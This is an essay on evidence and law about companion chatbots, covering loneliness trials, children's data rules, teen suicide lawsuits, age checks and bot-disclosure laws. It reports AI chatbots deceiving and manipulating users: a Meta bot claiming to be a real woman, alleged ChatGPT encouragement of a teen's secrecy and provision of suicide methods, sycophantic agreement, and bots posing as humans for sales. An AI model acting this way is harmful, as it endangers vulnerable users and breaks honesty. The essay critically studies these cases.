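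Companion users could be lonelier on average than other people even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. In an invented group of 1,000 young people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try a companion out of need, and a quarter of the others try one out of curiosity. Of the 300 users, 100 are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). A survey would find users more than twice as likely to be lonely, although the chatbots had changed nothing. In real surveys, a third factor, such as illness or moving to a new city, can also create a misleading link by making people both lonelier and more likely to be at home with a phone.

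The friendship figure helps test the designers' claim that users have no better listener. Even if every young person without a strong friendship had used a companion, they would make up about a fifth of companion users (7% of the whole sample, compared with the 33% who had used one). So more than three-quarters of these young users had at least one close friend, though they may not have wanted to tell that friend everything, and friends are often unavailable late at night.

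Following the same people over time helps researchers see which change comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. People who increased their use also became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes on a broader and more stable measure of connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the first result was intuitive and the increase in loneliness more surprising. The evidence for that increase is also weaker, because it depends on the measure used.

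*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the characters intensively tended to keep doing so. Those with the heaviest use at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and more than half of the original group had dropped out. The study also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it could not show that using the chatbot had reduced time with others. People who were already isolated might have used it more because they had more free time.

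### What changes when people stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned about half to give up AI for two weeks and the rest for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for cheating.

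Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. People in that group also saw more people in person, and worked no more or less. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the others.

Few participants had been using ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% used it mainly for productivity. The number of minutes they used it each day made no difference to the result, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping. Some wrote that without AI they had gone back to asking other people for things, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. Weizenbaum, Turkle and Sparrow were all concerned with machines that act as if they care. But people can stop asking relatives for recipes without believing that ChatGPT cares about them, so some loneliness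 may come from an effect of chatbots that these critics weren't considering.

The result deserves some caution because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most dependent on it. More people dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the others. Checks for uneven dropout gave similar estimates, but a small bias could account for an effect this small.

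Another trial supports the fear, which Klein and Turkle shared, that artificial comfort would make people less satisfied with human company. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks, some with an AI that agreed with them and others with a neutral one. The full study had 1,364 participants. People with the agreeable AI came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They did not see less of other people, but they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and an argumentative AI without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one,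 mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

The evidence therefore partly supports that fear. The effect is real but small, and it came from an AI that the researchers had told to take the user's side. A developer could avoid most of it by training the model to disagree when it should, but might not want to if most people prefer a model that doesn't.

The early critics wrote as if the danger were general, but none of them estimated how many people would be harmed. So far, the evidence does not show that chatbots harm most of their users. The trials, which lasted three to five weeks, found average effects that were small or indistinguishable from zero, and no one has run a randomised trial lasting a year.

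Averages can also hide a small number of people who are badly affected, including those whose deaths have led to lawsuits. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users would include one or two of them on average.

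## Were the warnings about children borne out?

Researchers recruited adults for their trials of ChatGPT and companion chatbots, so the small average effects they found are little evidence about children. But early critics worried most about children, and that worry predates SmarterChild. It began with cartoon mascots on food companies' websites.

### Pen pals from a cereal company

In *Web of Deception*, a report for the Center for Media Education, a Washington advocacy group, Montgomery and Pasnik (1996) described signing up to commercial websites and giving their age as five. Kellogg's sent an email suggesting an online Valentine card, signed "Love, Snap! Crackle! Pop!" Pepsi sent hints for a contest with a $25,000 computer shopping spree as a prize.

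American television rules barred the host of a children's show from pitching products to the audience and required broadcasters to mark the break between programmes and commercials. Fox dropped a planned cartoon about Chester Cheetah, a snack mascot, after parents' groups complained. No such rules covered the web, where Chester Cheetah hosted a section of the Frito-Lay site.

Montgomery and Pasnik expected the mascots to become much more persuasive once companies could animate them properly and combine them with data on each child. They thought many children might end up with advertisements as "keypals", or online pen pals. They quoted the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg, who imagined a screen asking a boy by name whether he would like the action figure from the film he saw last week. They wanted regulators to ban the collection of children's personal information and any direct interaction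 between children and product mascots.

*Cyber Seducers* (1996), a column in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the web "an enormous boon for scaremongers". But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took the centre's petition seriously. FTC staff replied that a website deceives people if it collects a child's details for one stated purpose and then uses them for another that parents would care about, without clearly telling the parents.

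Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998. The Center for Digital Democracy, which succeeded the Center for Media Education, credits the report with a key role. The Act requires websites for children under 13, and other sites that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. Congress thus accepted the report's argument about data, but the Act does not prohibit the other practice the report criticized, using cartoon mascots to befriend children.

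Characters that hold private conversations with individual children did arrive, most visibly on Character.AI. But users invented most of its characters, and the company made its money from subscriptions and advertising, not from characters that recommended products. The 1996 warning was right that characters would form relationships with children, but so far there is little sign of companies using those relationships to sell children things.

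### Invented secrets for real ones

In a 2005 argument about children aged nine to fourteen, Steeves and Kerr said that ELLEgirlBuddy, the teen magazine's fictional 16-year-old, plausibly violated the Canadian code for online shopping. The code said that companies must not exploit children's "credulity, lack of experience or sense of loyalty". ELLEgirlBuddy told stories about its family, body and life, and a girl who confided in return was giving true information in exchange for fiction. A separate rule banned marketing emails to children, but it didn't apply because the child always sent the first message.

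They also had four complaints about the 1998 Act:

- It stopped at 13, so it didn't protect most of a teen magazine's readers. Nobody had shown that a 13-year-old could manage alone online when a 12-year-old couldn't.
- Children could get round it in seconds. Candystand, a games site owned by Kraft, asked anyone under 13 for a parent's email address, but a child who went back and typed a different age got straight in. Beer.com turned away visitors under 18 and then accepted the same visitors with a new birth date.
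- Fixing that would create another problem. A site can only keep children out reliably if it checks everyone, which means adults must identify themselves too. Steeves and Kerr took this point from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.
- The FTC accepted a weaker form of parental consent when a company kept the data for itself, even if it used the data to market things back to the child. It asked for stronger consent only when the company passed the data on.

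The FTC's last distinction was sensible, because a stranger getting a child's address is worse than Kellogg's sending the child a Valentine. But the objection to it still holds, because chatbot companies now get much of the value of children's conversations by training their own models on them, without passing them to anyone.

The FTC has updated its rules under the Act twice, but they still protect only children under 13. In 2013 it extended them to photos, voice recordings, location and identifiers that track people across sites. Its 2025 changes, which most companies had to follow by April 2026, limit how long a company can keep children's data and require separate parental consent before sharing it with others. The FTC said in its commentary that sharing includes giving the data to another firm to train AI. A company training its own model needs only the ordinary consent, so in-house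 use still gets the lighter treatment that Steeves and Kerr complained about.

A general assistant can often avoid even the ordinary consent requirement, because the Act covers it only when the company knows that a particular user is under 13. In October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its acquisition of children's data, and eight states sued the company the next day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users were children. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

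### Santa and the pizza

Steeves and Kerr did not discuss whether a bot might say something obscene to a child. That was reasonable in 2005, since a person had to write every line a bot could produce, but Microsoft soon showed that a bot could do so anyway.

In December 2006, Microsoft invited families to add Santa Claus to their contacts on its messaging service. SmarterChild's co-founder, Robert Hoffer, remembered this happening a year later. Microsoft's *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006) promised children immediate answers about presents and reindeer. The company switched Santa on again the following December. *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa* (Mintz, 2007) reported that a reader of The Register, a British technology site, had complained that Santa brought up oral sex while chatting with the reader's young nieces about pizza. One of the site's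 writers got the same result by repeatedly inviting Santa to eat pizza. Santa replied that the subject was fun, "but I want to chat about something else".

The second half of that reply suggests that someone wrote it to change the subject when an adult typed something sexual. The program probably matched a pattern containing "eat" and so introduced children to the kind of obscenity the reply was meant to deflect.

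A Microsoft spokesman said that someone had been "pushing this thing" to misbehave, and that the company hadn't known the language was in the script. But offering Santa pizza several times is hardly an attack, and a small child would do the same. CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List* reported that the company deleted the wording, was "not completely satisfied" and discontinued Santa. The failure was small and ended within a few days.

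### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October, alleging that his long and intimate conversations with the company's characters had caused his death. She argued that the characters had said terrible things, and also that the app itself was a defective product, like a car with bad brakes.

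In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records on an app maker's website. The defendants had argued that the constitutional right to free speech ruled out all the claims and that the app wasn't a product. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where she complained about the ideas it expressed. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's commentary, Goldman interprets this as a sign that the court was uncomfortable with a new problem.

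She never had to return to the question, because the two sides agreed on a settlement in principle in January 2026. Garcia formally dropped the case on 15 October, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Other families settled at about the same time. Moen found no terms on the docket, and no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, is still open. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, his parents say he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it about his anxiety and the deaths of his dog and grandmother. They allege that ChatGPT went on to give him information about suicide methods and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family. By their count, his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than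 300 a day by April.

The family blames OpenAI's decisions for this. They say that when ChatGPT launched in 2022, it refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. Klein had recommended something similar to software designers 25 years earlier, and there is a decent case for it, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person feeling more alone. But a good listener also recognises when to involve someone else. The family argues that OpenAI had ChatGPT keep listening because this kept people chatting.

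OpenAI denies causing the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

Both sides could be right about the transcripts, because a language model can recommend a helpline in one reply and continue a dangerous conversation in the next. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, on the day the family sued, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones. The transcripts alone aren't enough to determine whether the conversations caused his death.

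In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability for defective products. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of late October 2026.

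### What the critics were watching for

If the families' accounts are accurate, they support Steeves and Kerr's main point that a program can exploit a child's trust and sense of loyalty. The Raines quote a message in which ChatGPT compares itself with Adam's brother, who had seen only what Adam let him see, and ends, "Still your friend." In testimony to a US Senate committee, Megan Garcia complained of chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025), which is close to what Steeves and Kerr feared from ActiveBuddy's logs.

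Steeves and Kerr expected children to trust a character who seemed to be another teenager. Adam Raine had no such character. His parents say his trust grew out of homework help from a program that was always available, remembered what he told it and rarely disagreed. The warning is only partly borne out, because the mechanism differs and the best evidence for the harm is a set of untested allegations.

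An observation by Montgomery and Pasnik in *Web of Deception* fits these cases better: parents trusted computers because children used them for schoolwork, and so supervised computer use less closely than television. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias also started using ChatGPT for school, and died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. "We felt that our son is totally safe," Habib says in Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

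None of the critics foresaw what a chatbot might say to a child about sex or suicide. They expected children to lose their privacy and to nag their parents for products such as biscuits. The politics of the time partly explains this. In 1996 the debate about sexual material online was about censorship, because Congress had just made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. Montgomery and Pasnik called that law "misguided" and proposed regulating advertising instead. They also pointed out that parents could already buy software that blocked sexual websites but did nothing about manipulative marketing. They saw sexual content as coming from sites that a filter could block, and treated the friendly character as a separate problem. In a companion chatbot, the friendly character can itself produce sexual content.

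### Rules that outsiders never saw

Microsoft didn't know what its Santa chatbot could say. Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to say some things that were worse.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that gave staff and contractors standards for the company's chatbots. The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after the reporter asked about them, and called the examples erroneous.

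With a scripted bot, a worried parent could in principle have asked to read the script. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the set of rules its developer trains and tests it against, and the public learned about Meta's only through a leak. The leaked document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children, but it does show that the danger wasn't due only to unpredictable technology, since people at the company had considered it and set the wrong limits.

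The FTC opened an inquiry the following month. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' attention, create and approve characters, test for harm to children, and enforce their age limits. The FTC used its power to gather information for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Montgomery and Pasnik had asked the same agency to investigate online marketing to children 29 years earlier.

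Character.AI, which had already built a more cautious model for teenagers, made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access by 25 November. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on a new version. *Web of Deception* had called for no direct interaction between children and product characters, and Congress had ignored it. After lawsuits and a scandal, both companies have come close to adopting that rule themselves.

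Such bans affect only some chatbots, and children use plenty of others. A survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, as OPB reported in October 2026 in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows*. That figure includes children who used one only once, for help with homework, so it doesn't measure harm. But OpenAI, for one, doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and asking for a birth date clearly isn't keeping younger children off chatbots.

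### Can a company tell who is a child?

Companies have more reason than they did in 2005 to find out whether a user is a child. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, has extra rules for users the operator knows are minors. Chatbot companies now mostly estimate age from behaviour and ask for proof only when someone disputes the estimate.

OpenAI began rolling out this system for ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates a user's age from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active, and how they use the service. If the user appears to be under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as sexual role play and self-harm. An adult mistaken for a teenager can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside age-verification company. Character.AI adopted a similar combination of age estimation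 and verification when it barred minors.

A child can't defeat software that estimates users' ages by going back and changing one box on a form, but the software makes mistakes, and they add up on a large service. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its software correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged and must prove their age or accept a teenager's version. A selfie doesn't settle every case, because in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, the best software was off by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

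Collecting identity documents to check users' ages creates a risk that the documents will be stolen. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs from a contractor that handled age disputes.

Steeves and Kerr's dilemma has therefore changed. Most adults don't have to identify themselves, but only because companies analyse how everyone behaves, a kind of surveillance that Steeves and Kerr objected to in children's games. Many users will probably prefer this to uploading a passport, especially since the companies already have their conversations.

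A better technical answer is to separate the organisation that checks someone's age from the one that needs to know it. The European Commission published a prototype of such a system in July 2025. A person proves their age once to a trusted source, such as a national identity scheme, and an app on their phone stores a certificate that they are over 18. Websites can request the certificate but receive no other information, not even a name. Everyone still has to identify themselves to somebody, and a child can still borrow a parent's phone, but the chatbot company never holds the identity documents. The large chatbot companies don't yet rely on anything like this, so for most of their users the warning about age checks has been borne out.

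Knowing a user's age only determines which rules the model should follow. Mathias Habib died about three months after OpenAI started estimating ages. According to his family's lawsuit, he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. A correct age would have helped him only if the model had reliably followed the stricter rules. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

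## Does it protect people to be told they are talking to a machine?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's companion chatbot law, requires operators to tell users they know are children that they are talking to a machine, and to remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. This duty comes from an old idea that chatbots are dangerous because people will mistake them for people.

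In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing treated a machine's success at passing for the person as a sign of intelligence. Critics of commercial chatbots saw such success as a threat to consumers. Steeves and Kerr traced the sales bot Nicole back to Turing's test, and Kerr's article with Marcus Bornfreund was subtitled "How Turing's Fast-Friends are Under-Mining Consumer Privacy".

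### Bots that passed for people

In several early cases, the fear was justified. Epstein (2007), in *From Russia, with Love*, describes nearly four months of affectionate emails with "Ivana", whom he had met through a dating service. He should have been hard to fool because he had directed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. After two months he noticed that the letters kept returning to Ivana's mother and friends and did not answer his questions. Then one mentioned a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod, and he found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit and snowing heavily there. He sent a line of random letters, signed with love, and got another long letter about Ivana's mother.

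Epstein concluded that he had been writing to a program. His test doesn't quite prove that, because a swindler pasting prepared letters into hundreds of emails would also have answered gibberish with news of the mother. Either way, his explanation of why he was fooled is convincing. The clumsy English lowered his expectations, and he wanted to believe that a beautiful woman cared about him.

The evidence on CyberLover, a Russian flirting program, is thinner. According to Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), the program was advertised on its website as able to chat up ten women at once and get their phone numbers, with the claim that none had yet realised it was a program. PC Tools, an anti-virus company, warned that identity thieves could use it. An employee of the site replied that the program learned only what people chose to reveal. Both companies were selling software,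 and Reuters reported no victims.

The clearest case is Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people looking for affairs. Hackers published its data in 2015. For the Gizmodo article *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, Annalee Newitz examined the site's source code and found 70,572 bot accounts, all but 43 with female profiles. Bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the site's 31 million male members and opened chats with about 11 million. Their opening lines included "how r u?" and "anybody home? lol".

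Those lines would not have fooled a judge in Turing's game for long, but a man only had to believe in the woman until he paid. With a free account, he had to buy credits before he could reply (Fortune, 2016). According to internal documents, 80% of first purchases came from men trying to answer a bot. The site's owner confirmed the practice after an audit by Ernst & Young and said it had ended by late 2015.

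In December 2016 the company paid about $1.6 million to settle with the FTC and a group of states, which had accused it of using fake profiles and failing to protect its customers' data. The FTC and the states didn't need a special law about bots to bring the case. The company's emails also showed that it had paid people to write fake profiles and chat with members. Customers who paid to talk to one of those employees had no better chance of an affair than customers who paid to talk to a bot.

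### Bots that nobody mistook

ActiveBuddy openly promoted SmarterChild and ELLEgirlBuddy as bots. Some younger children may have been confused, but many users knew SmarterChild was a program and told it they loved it anyway.

Steeves and Kerr reported that teenagers had confided in ELLEgirlBuddy "by the millions", yet still accused its makers of tricking them. A user could have falsely believed that ELLEgirlBuddy was a girl, that its friendliness was for the user's benefit, or both. A notice reading "this is a computer program" corrects only the first belief, but the second was the one that mattered to the magazine's sales.

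Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in the 1960s that ELIZA's users helped to deceive themselves, as MSDN Magazine (2015) recalled when it compared his program with Ashley Madison's bots. Heckman and Wobbrock made the same observation in an early legal paper, *Put Your Best Face Forward* (2000). They warned that lifelike sales programs could become so convincing that shoppers would not realise they were dealing with a limited machine, but they also accepted Reeves and Nass's finding that people respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one.

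This led them to advise designers to do more than label a program as a machine. A sales program should explain its intentions whenever customers ask, show what it has recorded about them, and say when it has no answer. They also recommended avoiding unnecessary realism, although they said a cartoon animal can draw people into a social response more easily than a realistic human can. If so, making a program look less human could make the problem worse.

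### What the disclosure laws require

Lawmakers mostly adopted the label. Four laws show how differently they have drafted it:

| Law | In force since | When users must get a notice |
|---|---|---|
| California bot law | 1 July 2019 | When someone uses a bot to deceive people into a purchase or a vote |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours during a long one |
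| California companion law | 1 January 2026 | When a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; always for known minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | At the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is AI |

California's first law is the narrowest. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" only if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the messages in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the section. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law covers accounts that run with almost no human involvement and exempts the platforms that host them.

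Ashley Madison's bots would probably have broken California's anti-bot law, but its paid employees would not, because they weren't bots. In Epstein's account, Ivana never asked for money, so the law wouldn't cover those letters. CyberLover mainly tried to get phone numbers, which involves neither a sale nor a vote, although its makers also advertised a setting for persuading people to top up their mobile credit. ELLEgirlBuddy promoted a magazine, but ActiveBuddy didn't hide that it was a bot, so the company would not have had to change anything. According to *California’s Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* (Eisert and Savage, 2019), the law also doesn't cover customer-service bots that help people pay a bill.

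California's companion law drops the requirement of intent and isn't limited to sales. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and Crowell & Moring thinks some general assistants could qualify. But operators must tell adults they are talking to a machine only if a reasonable person would be misled. Someone who pays for an app advertised as an AI girlfriend presumably wouldn't be, so its operator may not have to tell them. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies give the notice anyway, since users may sue.

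The bill had once been much broader. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that required a notice before any conversation and every three hours, for adults as well as children. It also required operators to take reasonable steps against strategies that keep people engaged by manipulating their emotions. A later analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments restricted the notices and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and that some supporters withdrew. The final law leaves out the rule on manipulation, which would have covered the clingy farewells that companion apps use on people who know they are talking to an AI.

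New York's law requires notices for everyone, whether or not they might be misled. It exempts customer-service bots and systems sold mainly for research or productivity, and the state's attorney general enforces it. The European rule is the widest, covering almost any AI system that deals directly with people, except for some police uses. It requires no notice when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, including a duty in the same article to put machine-readable marks on generated content, but it did not propose changing the date for the chatbot notice.

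### What happens when people are told

People need the notice more now than they did when bots typed "anybody home? lol". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's game with 284 people. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, well above chance. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, included for comparison, 23% of the time.

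The persona made the difference, and companies choose the personas their chatbots use. These judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were looking for it. A customer who doesn't suspect a machine should be easier to fool.

Telling customers they are talking to a machine can greatly affect whether they buy. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied a finance company's sales calls to more than 6,200 of its customers. A voice bot that didn't identify itself sold about as well as the company's proficient staff and four times as well as its inexperienced staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the bot knew less and cared less when it identified itself, although it followed the same script.

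Knowing that a machine wrote a kind message also changes how people feel about it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine experiments with 6,282 people. A language model wrote the replies, but participants found them more empathetic and supportive when told that a person had written them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but telling recipients about the AI reduced the effect.

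These experiments show that people care whether they are dealing with a human. They don't show that a notice protects someone who has been talking to the same chatbot for months, because the participants were reacting to new information, while a regular user of a companion app already knows it is a machine.

Labels protect people less against arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy and told them different things about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale. People mostly believed the labels, but a message labelled as AI was about as persuasive as one labelled as the work of a human expert. This would make sense if people respond mainly to the facts in a message, as Hackenburg's much larger experiments on chatbots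 suggest.

Telling people they are talking to a machine may even harm their privacy. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had 239 people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some were told that it was fully automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who thought it was automated were less afraid to reveal things about themselves and showed sadness more openly. A chatbot company that keeps its logs could therefore collect more intimate material by giving an honest notice, unless the notice also said who could read the conversation.

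No large trial has yet tested whether the three-hourly reminders reduce attachment. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that they might do harm, since some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person, and a reminder could distress someone who is isolated and attached to it. Their argument draws on related research, not on a test of the reminders themselves. It fits the trials of friendly chatbots, in which people became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI. California's reminder to children also suggests taking a break, which may be more useful than repeating that the chatbot is an AI.

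There is better evidence for Heckman and Wobbrock's advice that programs should admit what they don't know. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions to answer using an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers, but a warning about a particular answer gave them a reason to check it, which a general statement that the tool is a machine does not do.

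### A label and what comes after it

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he was exchanging romantic messages with Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. In August, Reuters reported that the conversation had opened with a warning that AI generated the messages, but his first few texts had pushed the warning off the screen.

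This was the kind of deception early critics feared, and it happened even though the company had provided a label. California's and New York's companion laws require notices but don't expressly forbid a chatbot from contradicting them. A rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human would be easier to defend than a timed reminder. Developers can test whether a chatbot follows the rule, though a language model may still break it occasionally.

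Defenders of disclosure can reasonably answer the experiments on attachment by saying that a notice is meant to let people decide what they are paying for and whom they are talking to, not to cure loneliness. The almost 80% fall in purchases in Luo's study supports them, because it suggests that most customers who bought without a notice would not have bought if they had known. Even if the bot was as good as the finance company's best staff, as the company could argue, and the notice scared customers away from a decent service, they were entitled to make that choice for bad reasons.

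Courts can use the same reasoning without a special bot law. Kelley Drye's *Bots and False Advertising* describes a lawsuit in which the games company Skillz accused its rival Papaya of letting people who played for cash prizes think that all their opponents were human. Papaya argued that it had never said so, but a federal court in New York let the claim proceed because words such as "players" could imply it. People can't agree to a fair contest without knowing whether their opponents are human, and the same is true of agreeing to a date.

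It also matters where the company puts the information. In *The rise of speculative devices*, Downes asks about an Ashley Madison customer who could have learned about the bots from the terms of service but never read them, and few people would call that customer informed.

The warning about bots that pass for people has proved correct, and disclosure is the right remedy for fake dates, hidden salespeople and paid contests against undisclosed bots. But disclosure does not solve the whole problem. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* observes that even a clearly labelled chatbot can lead users to imagine a mind behind it, and lists features that companies could remove, including invented life stories and the word "I". Removing these features may help less than the group hopes, because Klein's CASPER avoided "I" in 1999 and its sympathetic messages still kept people playing.

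Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the FTC, focused on what companies do with people's trust. In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, he told them to mark paid content in a chat, be honest about how they use customers' data, and not exploit attachment to sell things. One of his examples was a bot that pleads with a customer who is trying to cancel a subscription. That customer already knows it is a bot, so telling them again would not help.

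## Who answers for what a chatbot says or agrees to?

A company whose bot misleads a customer may want to blame the bot. In the 1990s, before SmarterChild existed, lawyers began asking who is responsible for a program's actions, but they were interested in programs that bought and sold things. MIT's Media Lab ran a test marketplace called Kasbah, where programs haggled with each other on people's behalf and buyers could choose an "anxious", "cool-headed" or "frugal" bidding style. One software designer imagined a program that would pick a romantic comedy every Friday, order a pepperoni pizza to go with it, and charge both to its owner's Visa card.

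In *Spirits in the Material World* (1999), Kerr used these examples to ask whether the resulting deals would be legal. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model laws for the provinces, had commissioned him to find out whether computers could enter into contracts. He started writing about friendly bots later.

### Two minds and a machine

Lawyers traditionally describe a contract as a meeting of minds. Each side must be a legal person, be able to understand the deal, and agree to it freely, and a program meets none of these conditions.

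Vending machines had caused little trouble, because the owner sets the price and the customer accepts it by putting in a coin. Kerr thought the new programs were different because they would work out the terms themselves, and their owners might never see those terms.

Since the nineteenth century, English judges have held people to a deal if they behaved in a way that would make a reasonable person think they had agreed, whatever they privately intended. Kerr accepted that this rule covers a program that carries out its owner's plan. But he argued that if the program makes an offer its owner neither knew about nor predicted, the owner hasn't done anything that looks like agreeing to it.

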